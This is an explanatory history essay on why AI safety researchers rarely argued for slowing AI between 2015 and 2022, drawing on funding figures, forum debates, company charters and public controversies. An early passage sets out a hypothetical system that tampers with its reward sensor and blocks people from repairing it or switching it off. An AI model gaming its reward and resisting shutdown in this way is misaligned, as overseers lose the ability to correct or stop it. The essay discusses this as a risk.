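# The taboo on advocating AI slowdown inside the AI safety community, 2015–2022

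## Who made up the AI safety community, and what would slowing AI have meant?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2014 it was little more than two institutes and their supporters. By 2022 it had several hundred members, wealthy donors and research teams inside the leading AI companies. Many members thought AI might cause human extinction, but few publicly argued for developing it more slowly. Essays attacking this silence began to appear on the community's own forums in 2022. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) agreed with an earlier essay by the pseudonymous writer lc that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. Whether that word fits depends a good deal on who these people were, how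 close they were to the companies building AI, and what slowing AI would have meant.

### The ideas they shared

The community's central concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. It added that some experts put the figure as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%.

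Much of the technical work concerned alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, framed this as whether AI systems will reliably do what we want them to do. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post explaining the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's interest in the field, gives an example from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The AI company DeepMind had built such a system to play Atari games, with the game score as the reward. A far more capable system, acting outside a game, could earn the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then stopping anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would formally be a correct solution to the task, but only a sophisticated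 system could find it, so a system might look safe in testing and misbehave once put to serious use.

Capabilities research is work to make AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safe. It overlaps with safety research in practice, since researchers need large models to study how large models fail. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the safeguards arrive first. The idea appealed to people who liked technology in general, because they could care about the order in which inventions arrived without opposing invention itself.

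### The people and the money

The best early accounts of the field's size come from its budgets. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts, reports that two organisations did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. One was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which worked mostly on large strategic questions. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which pursued a technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, was a much smaller group that studied how AI might develop and what effects it might have.

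Spending roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, and doubled again in 2016, to perhaps $6.6 million. By then more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety, but their teams were tiny. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. DeepMind, which Google owned, probably had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and OpenAI had at most about one. Farquhar's company figures are rough because he estimated researchers' time from conversations and assumed a cost of $300,000 per head. He also left out people in mainstream computer science whose work might have proved relevant.

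He wrote that the field did little focused outreach, largely because its organisations were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issues badly. He was writing about publicity in general and did not mention a slowdown, but his remark is evidence that by early 2017 some of the community's public reticence was deliberate.

80,000 Hours estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions on advancing capabilities. It estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the problem in 2022, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. Even at the top of that range, the group was too small to have slowed AI much just by not working on it, so any sizeable slowdown would have required persuading outsiders.

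Much of the money came from a few people. Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025), worked mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it made AI risk a major priority, at first more in senior staff time than in grants. It did so because it believed there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that would bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

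Members did much of their arguing on two websites. LessWrong grew around Yudkowsky's writing and the rationalists, people who try to reason better and to follow arguments even to odd conclusions. The EA Forum served effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Posts and comments on these sites are a large part of the evidence for what members thought about the pace of AI, which overrepresents people who like to write in public.

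AI companies were also involved, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how closely they mixed with safety researchers. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. One of them, Demis Hassabis, appears in the group photograph with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Grace and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director that December. To encourage candour, the organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission.

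Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for that conference. Six years later he led the first large investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had set up with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic (2021) reported that Moskovitz also took part and that the round raised $124 million, more than twice what 80,000 Hours estimated the whole field had spent in 2020. The same announcement listed the team's earlier research, which included well-known safety papers and GPT-3, the most powerful language model of its day. So community members who called on the leading AI companies to slow down would have been addressing friends, former colleagues and, in a few cases, businesses in which the community's own donors held a stake.

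### What "slowing AI" could mean

People who argued about slowing AI often had different policies in mind. Grace used the phrase broadly, to cover three of them.

The simplest meaning of "slowing AI" is less AI progress overall, as would happen if general funding for AI declined. Such a cut would slow work on harmless and useful systems as well as dangerous ones.

A more selective policy shifts effort from work that leads more directly to danger to other work. In Grace's example, widespread concern about very large AI models might lead researchers and funders to take up other projects. Total spending on AI need not fall. This is close to differential technological development, and Grace acknowledged that the community already gave it serious attention under names like that.

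The third policy is to halt a category of work until people can be highly confident that it is safe. For example, AI researchers might agree that certain systems posed catastrophic risks and that nobody should develop them until that changed. If a type of system turned out to be inherently unsafe, the halt would be permanent. The policy aims to make safety a condition of going ahead, and slower progress is a by-product.

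An objection to one of these policies may not apply to the others. For example, the concern that slower AI would delay medical advances is a strong objection to cutting all AI funding, but a much weaker one to halting work on a single class of very large models while work on medical systems continues.

Grace also distinguished between not speeding AI up and actively slowing it down, which matters more for the question of a taboo. In her experience, "Don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular principle in the community, while strategies for actively slowing it down were dismissed or ignored. The popular principle applies to a person's own conduct, such as whether to spend a career on capabilities research or put millions of dollars into it. Actively slowing AI means trying to change what other people do. Grace's list of ways to do it includes payments, public criticism, regulating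 the supply of computing power, and persuading researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to stop. A person can turn down a job at an AI company without quarreling with anybody, but campaigning against the company's main project will almost certainly start a quarrel.

She granted that people in the community thought about coordinating to slow down at some future point, such as when a company was ready to deploy a dangerous system. But she thought they weren't considering working to slow AI now, and weren't willing to aim at slowness openly instead of "wincing" and approaching it under another description. She added that the second criticism might be unfair.

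Grace wrote that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might be different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. But she was well placed to observe the community. She had been at Puerto Rico in 2015, and in her essay she thanks 28 people by name for discussion or encouragement, including Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's 2016 post offers some independent support. In it, Open Philanthropy suggested that government regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or worse. It gave slowing AI development as one example of the harm, reasoning that the systems of the day posed few risks and did significant good. Weaker evidence comes from LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI*, an index page that lists more than forty posts on the subject, the earliest from February 2022. Users assign posts to such pages unevenly, so there may well be older discussions that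 nobody has indexed.

"Don't speed it up" was a popular principle, but it did not stop people who worried about AI from building some of the most capable systems in the world. Grace remarked elsewhere in the essay that a lot of AI safety people had gone into capabilities work, and that some ran companies that did it.

### Main events, 2015–2023

- January 2015: The Puerto Rico conference took place from 2 to 5 January. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter shortly afterwards, which CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates to 11 January. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and the heads of several AI laboratories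 signed alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky.
- December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good, and enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly.
- May 2020: OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 could perform tasks outside its explicit training after seeing few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not. It attributed the change to scale, and that made it easier to believe that money and computing power would go on producing more capable systems.
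- Early 2021: Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. They announced the $124 million investment on 28 May.
- 2022: lc posted *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* on LessWrong on 5 April. *Ways to buy time* followed on 12 November, and Grace's essay on 22 December.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public, an event that HISTORY.com's editors record in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Grace's essay came out three weeks later.
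- March 2023: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the organisation behind the 2015 letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's page bears the date 22 March, but the letter reached the public on 29 March, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023).

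## What positions did its members take on the pace of AI before 2022?

Members of the AI safety community disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make people safer. Some suspected it would make them less safe. Others thought the pace mattered little compared with the amount of safety research, that it would be better to slow down later, or that a slowdown would be welcome but nobody could bring about a useful one. A few openly called for restraint.

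### Faster might be safer

In September 2015 Nick Beckstead, who had left FHI for the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to estimate whether faster AI progress would make human extinction more or less likely in a GiveWell blog post, *Differential technological development*. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, wanted to know which sciences would be dangerous to speed up.

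Beckstead started from an argument he and his colleagues sometimes heard, that speeding up AI is harmful because safety researchers have not yet done enough. The counterargument was that safe advanced AI could protect people from other catastrophes, so the sooner it arrived, the fewer years humanity would spend exposed to them.

Beckstead took his numbers from a survey of people at a 2008 FHI conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe advanced AI would reduce those other risks to almost nothing. Getting AI a year earlier then removes 0.16 points of risk. It raises total risk only if the lost year of preparation adds more than that to the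 risk from AI itself, an increase of about 3.3% on the original 5 points.

Beckstead couldn't think of a reasonable way to model how much losing a year of safety research would add to the risk from AI, so he gave an illustration. If 20 more years of research would halve that risk, from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds an average of 0.125 percentage points. That is less than the 0.16 points avoided by getting AI a year sooner, so on these figures faster AI is safer.

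The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. Beckstead worked out the break-even point for readers with other views:

| Risk from AI, as a multiple of all other risks | Increase in AI risk that cancels the benefit of getting AI one year sooner |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% |
| 0.3 | 3.92% |
| 1 | 1.18% |
| 3 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 0.12% |

In his illustration, each lost year raises the risk from AI by 2.5% of its starting value, so speeding AI up increases the total risk once AI is more than about half as dangerous as all the other risks combined. For instance, if we replace the conference's 5% with the 10% that 80,000 Hours guessed in 2022 and keep the other risks at 14 points, a lost year adds 0.25 points of AI risk and removes only 0.16 points of other risk. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, commented under the post that his own ratio of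 AI risk to other risks was close to 10, so under the model he still had reason to oppose speeding AI up. The argument for speed was therefore weakest for the people most afraid of AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly concluded that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI makes up a large share of it.

Beckstead concluded that the net effect was unclear, though people sometimes treat his post as a case for speed. He had little confidence in the conference's estimates, and he pointed out that the other risks would not really arrive evenly. If AI were due in 2050 and some dangerous new manufacturing technology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the manufacturing risk, because AI would have come first anyway. Still, Open Philanthropy presumed by default that technological progress is good, so an unclear result gave it little reason to pay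 for a slowdown. Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, all influential in the community, were among those who commented on a draft, so they knew the argument, though they did not necessarily agree with it.

Another argument for speed was overhang, the unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump afterwards. If researchers stopped improving AI software for ten years while chip makers carried on, whoever made the missing discovery after research resumed could run it at once on far more hardware than existed before the pause. AI might then go from unimpressive to dangerous with little warning. Steady progress would give people weaker systems to learn from along the way. Beckstead listed hardware overhang among the things his model left out. Grace had heard a version of the argument in which faster work on capabilities makes progress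 smoother, and smoothness matters more than the number of years.

This objection is strong against halting software research alone, but weak against limiting the supply of computing power, because that would hold back hardware too.

Some people also thought that safety research is most valuable just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers can study systems like the ones that worry them. Beckstead allowed for this possibility. OpenAI later reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a year of delay in 2016 was worth much less than a year of delay just before dangerous AI arrives. That is a reason to save the delay for later, but it doesn't justify hurrying through the final years. Grace described the resulting strategy as getting as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stopping to do the safety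 work.

Some evidence, however, favored starting safety research early. At the Future of Life Institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, technical researchers discussed AI systems that remain uncertain about their own goals and so have less reason to resist being switched off. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, reported in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that they thought this possible, but only with "a ground-up reimagining of reinforcement learning". He took it as an example of a good safety idea that researchers had to study early so that the field could build it into AI systems. A company that first takes up such an idea a year before finishing its system can make little use of it.

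### More safety research, not less AI

Other members set aside the question of whether slower was safer and asked where an extra dollar or hour would do the most good. In a 2016 thread on the EA Forum, one commenter offered a short calculation. Call the full benefit of slowing AI by some amount 1, if slower really is safer, and the harm −1 if it is not. Someone who puts the odds at 60:40 in favour of slower should expect a benefit of

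0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2,

or a fifth of the full effect. The commenter doubted that slower was clearly safer for two of Beckstead's reasons, the exposure to other risks and the build-up of hardware.

The other half of the calculation was that AI research was orders of magnitude larger than AI safety research, so an extra unit of effort would make far more difference to safety. From the two halves, the commenter concluded that working on safety was at least hundreds of times more effective than trying to change the speed of AI software. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to what a field already spends, a hundredfold difference in size is enough to support that conclusion, because 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500. The real difference was probably larger. AI Impacts put safety spending in 2016 at perhaps $6.6 million, and another participant in the thread used a figure of $10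 billion for AI research in general.

The answer depends much more on the difference in size than on the 60:40 odds. Someone completely certain that slower was safer would get 1 instead of 0.2, which changes the answer only by a factor of five.

A participant in the same thread asked whether the size of AI research was actually a reason to slow it down, since a slight shift towards caution might remove more research than the whole safety field produced. In the participant's example, the same effort could either raise safety research from $1 million to $10 million, a gain of $9 million, or spread norms of caution that reduce general AI research from $10 billion to $9.9 billion, a loss of $100 million. The participant admitted that this comparison favours slowing only if absolute amounts matter more than proportions, and wasn't sure whether they do. Somebody else objected that research has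 diminishing returns, so the first few million dollars buy much more than the same sum added to a field that already has billions. Another reply was that some problems have thresholds below which extra effort achieves little, and that AI was weird enough for this to deserve some thought.

In the simplest case, proportions are the right measure, because the total safety research done before advanced AI arrives equals yearly research multiplied by the years left. A tenfold increase in yearly research multiplies the total by ten, while slowing AI by 1% adds about 1% to the years left and so to the total. By this measure, the first commenter was right about 2016.

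But the answer depended on the safety field being tiny. By 2020, when 80,000 Hours put safety spending at around $50 million, a tenfold increase would have cost $450 million, compared with $9 million in the calculation. The answer also assumed that money could substitute for time, but training a researcher or negotiating a treaty takes years, however large the budget. Finally, it treated slowing AI as something campaigners buy in small amounts, like research, but a law that stopped the largest training runs would cost its supporters about the same whether the industry spent $10 billion or $100 billion.

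Other participants in the thread warned that AI researchers would resent an attempt to slow them down and might stop supporting work on safety.

The published version of this position was differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and Ord endorsed in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord wrote that preventing a risky technology altogether "may be too difficult". The Wikipedia article *Differential technological development* quotes this passage and describes Christiano's view that faster progress does a lot for human welfare over the next few decades but cannot matter as much for the far future. For both Ord and Christiano, the order in which technologies arrived mattered more than the overall speed. Ord preferred to speed up the safeguards because he thought this was more feasible, and did not argue that holding back the dangerous technology would be bad.

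### Slowing down later

The most prominent statements about pace came from conferences and companies, and they put any slowdown in the future.

The Future of Life Institute published 23 of the AI principles discussed at Asilomar. Ariel Conn's article for the institute, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), quotes the principle on races: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." The principle does not mention speed, so a company could follow it while moving as fast as it liked, provided it did not skimp on safety to do so. Conn's interviewees doubted that anyone could enforce even that much. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be hard to police unless people accepted it.

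In conversation, the participants went somewhat further. According to Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, people thinking about arms races wanted whoever got close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to have time to test it before release. They feared that two evenly matched teams would both skip the tests. Alexander concluded that this called for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. He also thought most of the proposed principles were "generic platitudes".

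The choice of venue recalled a 1975 meeting at Asilomar where biologists had agreed to ban certain genetic experiments. One reader of Alexander's account thought the biologists had only delayed science, and was pleased that the AI meeting seemed "more an exchange of ideas than a throttling of scientific research". The organisers first had to make AI safety research itself acceptable, and one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on it. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. When people hid even an interest in safety, a call to slow down would have sounded much more extreme than it did five years later.

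OpenAI made the most specific promise. In its April 2018 Charter, it committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

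This promise applied only if another project was ahead of OpenAI and close to success, and only if OpenAI approved of that project's values and the project was not reckless. It also did not commit anyone to slowing down. If OpenAI had joined the leading project, that project might have felt able to take more time, or it might have used the extra staff to finish sooner.

Meanwhile, OpenAI intended to move quickly. The Charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The same month, OpenAI's Jack Clark wrote in testimony to the US House of Representatives that much of its research was about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities in specific areas (Clark 2018). One part of the Charter did point towards restraint in the near term. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish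 less of its research, which might slow down everyone else. Eight years later, in *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), left out the Charter's promise to stop competing, but expected "periods" in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Demis Hassabis described a possible pause at a later stage. On DeepMind's own podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked him whether the company had a responsibility to hit pause at any point. "Potentially," he answered. In Google DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, he says he had always imagined a "grey zone" close to AGI, where the best course might be to stop pushing the performance of AI systems and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. He wanted the world's best scientists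 and mathematicians to drop their other work and help. *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*, a collection of quotations posted on LessWrong, dates the episode to 15 March 2022, slightly after this period, but he was describing a view he had held for some time.

Hassabis had mentioned some signs he would look for on the way to AGI, such as a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that held up. One LessWrong reader asked how he could be sure that these would appear long enough before AGI to leave time for a pause, and why, if there was so much important work to do, it shouldn't begin now. Another doubted that Hassabis would have the power to stop, since Google owned DeepMind and might ignore its safety commitments once serious money was at stake. These concerns have since become more pressing. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May 2026 that Hassabis predicted AGI could arrive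 in four years or sooner, which would put the grey zone close.

People outside the companies made a similar argument about the timing of laws. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Freitas-Groff (2017) compared AI safety work at the time to climate change work in 1900, because nearly all of the problems lay in the future. He thought it at least plausible that regulating AI then would do harm, but that better coordination among the main developers and rules for existing technologies, such as autonomous weapons, might already be worth pursuing. A comment from the same year, under *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, gave a practical reason for not waiting. The commenter, who claimed an inside view of policy circles, warned that governments were becoming interested in AI anyway, and would make less carefully considered policy if the people who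 had thought about it most stayed out.

### A delay too short to help

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than any of these people about the outcome if AI development continued unchanged, but he still did not favour a public campaign to slow it down. In September 2021 he answered questions in an online chat with invited, mostly anonymous participants. The transcript came out that November.

Yudkowsky expected the first group able to build AGI to have a lead of between three months and two years over the next one. He thought making AGI safe would take longer than that, so even if the leader behaved responsibly, somebody else would soon build an unsafe system and everyone would die. On this view, a delay is valuable only if it gives the careful group enough time to make its system safe. He did not know how to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, even in the best plausible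 case, and he knew of no approach to alignment that would succeed in that time.

One participant asked about making the public afraid of AI research so that all projects would become harder. Yudkowsky suggested that this might gain three months, or perhaps two years, and use up a great deal of goodwill. He asked, "what's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also thought the plan could backfire. If researchers made a breakthrough in alignment, public fear might make it impossible to run a project that used it. Officials might also decide that the government had to build AGI first, to keep it in good hands.

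The participant replied that lack of public support had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not deny this, but answered that the public had rejected good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science into other countries, so it was a poor example of steering public fear towards a sensible end. The example shows that public fear is indiscriminate, but that is not much of a drawback to someone who thinks every version of a technology would currently kill everyone.

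Another participant thought that Yudkowsky was describing a coordination problem, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a world in which humanity had a "collective telepathic hivemind". He considered the problem technical given any level of cooperation he thought remotely plausible.

Yet he did want to slow AI research in one respect. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource, which researchers used up by publishing. Announcing a result used up a little, explaining how they got it used up more, and releasing the code and the finished model used up the most. Because publications brought status and higher salaries, researchers had a strong incentive to continue. He wanted DeepMind and other companies to let their staff keep discoveries secret without losing promotions. At the prompting of the researcher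 Andrew Critch, he added in a preface to the transcript that pessimism about coordination could be self-fulfilling, and that it was better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

Yudkowsky thought time was valuable, but he dismissed public pressure as a way of gaining it, largely because he could not see how it would lead to a final victory. Grace later suspected that people worried about AI tended to treat any delay that could not last forever as no delay at all. This criticism is partly fair to Yudkowsky. He did assign some value to an extra year, but a measure can be worth taking even if it does not lead to a final victory.

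### The people who asked for restraint

Tomasik was one of the few who made a general case against fast progress. In *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project* (2015), he argued that fast development risks creating extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society knows how to use them well. As a rule of thumb, he thought that advancing technology might do more harm than good, with many exceptions. He wanted a "more peaceful, democratic, and enlightened world" first. But his proposals were mostly indirect. He suggested easing the arms race between AI developers so that they took fewer risks, supporting MIRI, and encouraging philosophical sophistication, none of which would have required anybody to confront an AI company.

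In December 2015, six days after OpenAI announced itself with a billion dollars in pledges, Alexander publicly objected to its plan to share its research. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagines a Dr Good, who discovers how to build a superintelligence but waits to switch it on until he has tested it. If Dr Good has put his findings online, a Dr Amoral can download them and switch the machine on without waiting. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". Alexander wanted to keep control of the pace, but his argument was against sharing dangerous work, and it left careful developers free to go ahead.

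In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that they should regulate AI before it caused a disaster. Conn reports that around the same time he said AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor that raced ahead would crush any company that didn't. On that view, no single company can safely hold back, and only a rule that binds all of them would help. Musk was still a co-chair of OpenAI, so he was asking for rules that would apply to his own organisation. He was also far too famous to be typical of the community, and could annoy AI researchers without losing his job or his funding.

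Some less prominent members defended slowing AI as a serious option in the 2016 thread, posting under usernames on a small forum. The Future of Life Institute campaigned from 2015 for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which would have halted one use of AI but left research towards AGI alone. It is hard to find anyone prominent in the community who called before 2022 for a stop to training the most powerful general systems, as the institute itself did in March 2023.

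### How common each view was

Evidence on how many people held these views is poor because it consists of essays, company documents and forum threads, none of which is a sample of the membership. Public statements also overrepresent institutions, which had staff to write them and relationships to protect. That may be why the view that AI should be slowed down later rather than immediately looks so dominant.

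The best evidence of what ordinary members thought comes from retrospective accounts in 2022. Grace had heard people argue against slowing AI on the grounds that faster progress is safer, that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks, and that the effort is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". The views of Beckstead and Yudkowsky, or simpler versions of them, had therefore spread to others. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with parts of Grace's essay but agreed with her that there was relatively little work on slowing AI, in the sense of reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

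In the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander wrote that "a lot of people in AI safety" believed the best chance was to delay superintelligent AI until researchers knew how to align it. He gave no numbers, and opinion may have shifted quickly in the year before he wrote. But if he was right, support for delay was much more common than public arguments for it. One possible explanation comes from a participant in the 2016 thread, who remarked that anyone trying to slow down AI research would not want people to know, and so would not write articles about it on a public forum.

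## Why did safety researchers fear alienating machine learning researchers?

The participant in the 2016 EA Forum thread who thought nobody would campaign openly for a slowdown was worried about how AI researchers would react. Most leading AI researchers worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Several people in the thread thought that these researchers would resent any attempt to slow their work, and that the safety field could not afford to lose their goodwill. No single comment contains the whole argument, but together the comments make this case:

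1. AI researchers will build any advanced AI system, so they are the people who will have to make it safe.
2. They far outnumber safety researchers and have much more power.
3. Most of them are currently indifferent to AI safety or mildly in favour of it.
4. A campaign against their work would make them hostile.
5. The campaign would gain only a short delay, which is worth less than the support it would lose.

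### The 2016 thread

The person who started the thread found it strange how little the community did to slow AI down. One commenter replied that any method of slowing AGI research would probably antagonise most AI researchers "with relatively little actual slowdown". The commenter thought it would be more valuable to build alliances with those researchers and get them to care about safety, so that more of their research took it into account.

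Another comment described AI researchers at the time as ranging from people who thought AI safety was stupid but didn't mind it to people who thought it was "really important" but wanted AI research to continue anyway. If researchers learned that people were trying to slow them down in the name of safety, the commenter expected the indifferent ones to become opponents and the friendly ones to decide that safety advocates were out to get them.

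Whether the lost support outweighs the delay depends on how long the delay is. If, as before, what matters is yearly safety research multiplied by the years left, a campaign that slows AI by 1% does net harm once hostility costs the safety field more than 1% of its yearly output. A campaign that halves the speed of AI doubles the years left, and breaks even if it costs the field half its output. In general, if the campaign slows AI by a fraction *s* and shrinks yearly safety research by a fraction *h*, the total changes by a factor of

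(1 − *h*) / (1 − *s*),

which is greater than 1 only if *s* is larger than *h*.

The participants were thinking of small slowdowns. Even the one who favoured spreading norms of caution imagined a slowdown of only 1%. Spending on AI safety had roughly doubled in both 2015 and 2016, so if hostility from machine learning researchers had prevented a single doubling, the field would have had half the budget it could otherwise have had. On these figures the fear was reasonable in 2016. But the argument is much weaker against a campaign that would slow AI a lot, and the calculation leaves out benefits other than safety research that extra years might bring, such as time for governments to respond.

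The expected hostility also explains the advice to keep quiet. If people who wanted a slowdown had good reason not to post about it, the shortage of such posts is weak evidence that there were few of them. Secrecy was also risky, because researchers would probably have been angrier to discover a hidden effort to slow them down than to face an open one.

One comment compared the situation to life under a totalitarian regime, while admitting that this might not be a great analogy. In the analogy, a citizen urges people to topple the regime and says it's weird that nobody else talks about it. The police send him to a gulag, and he learns that others kept quiet to avoid the same punishment.

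The commenter who had offered the 60:40 calculation objected to this, saying that AI researchers were smart scientists and engineers, not "ogres or tyrants". They knew how much good their work could do and had seen ill-informed campaigns against genetically modified crops, vaccines and nuclear power. Some people opposed AI in the same way, with no interest in its benefits, and the commenter thought researchers might understandably mistake someone like Bostrom, who had written a lot about those benefits, for one of them. The commenter also found the comparison needlessly offensive, since some researchers' families may have fled the Soviet Union.

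The objection is right that the analogy treats researchers unfairly. They could not arrest anybody, and the worst most of them could do was ignore safety research or decline to work with the people who did it. However, the objection also supports keeping quiet, for a different reason than the fear of punishment in the analogy. It holds that researchers are right to be wary of people who attack technology, and they might not recognise a careful argument for slowing AI as any different.

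The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later stated the fear more bluntly, in a passage that Grace quotes in her 2022 essay. He thought an attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

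Byrnes predicted that campaigning for regulation would create hostility and would not slow AI down. The case against campaigning is strongest if both predictions are true, because the hostility would then bring no benefit. If regulation might succeed, the hostility has to be weighed against the time gained. Grace thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about regulation, since governments already slow down medical research and nuclear energy, even though these also offer benefits such as cures and jobs.

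### Reactions to milder warnings

In 2015 and 2016 the community's best-known public appeals were for more safety research, and even these met some hostility. On 21 December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who destroyed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites had given up sledgehammers for something more powerful, "bad ideas", and wanted a world largely free of risk and innovation. The nominees included people who warned of an AI apocalypse, advocates of a ban on "killer robots", and states in Europe and elsewhere that favoured taxi drivers over car-sharing.

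On 19 January 2016, the think tank ITIF gave its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists", who had received 27% of a month-long public vote. In the announcement (ITIF, 2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He granted that neither was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. But he thought that society should be accelerating AI, and that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less research.

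The award shows how easily a warning about AI could get someone called a Luddite, even someone funding AI research. But it is weak evidence about machine learning researchers, because ITIF was a think tank and anyone could vote. Some computing professionals disliked the award. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called it "dumb" in a blog post for ACM Ubiquity, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientists' professional society.

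The community's allies responded by saying that they did not want to slow AI down. Stuart Russell was a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute. Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that the movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed open letters on beneficial AI and autonomous weapons, and that investment in AI had grown as the debate about its risks intensified. They also argued that safety research protects the field, because accidents could damage public confidence and slow research down.

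This was a sensible reply to ITIF, but it made it harder to campaign for slower AI later, because doing so would have contradicted a public assurance from two of the movement's best-known advocates and might have embarrassed Russell in front of his colleagues. A little over seven years later, Tegmark's institute published the letter calling for a pause.

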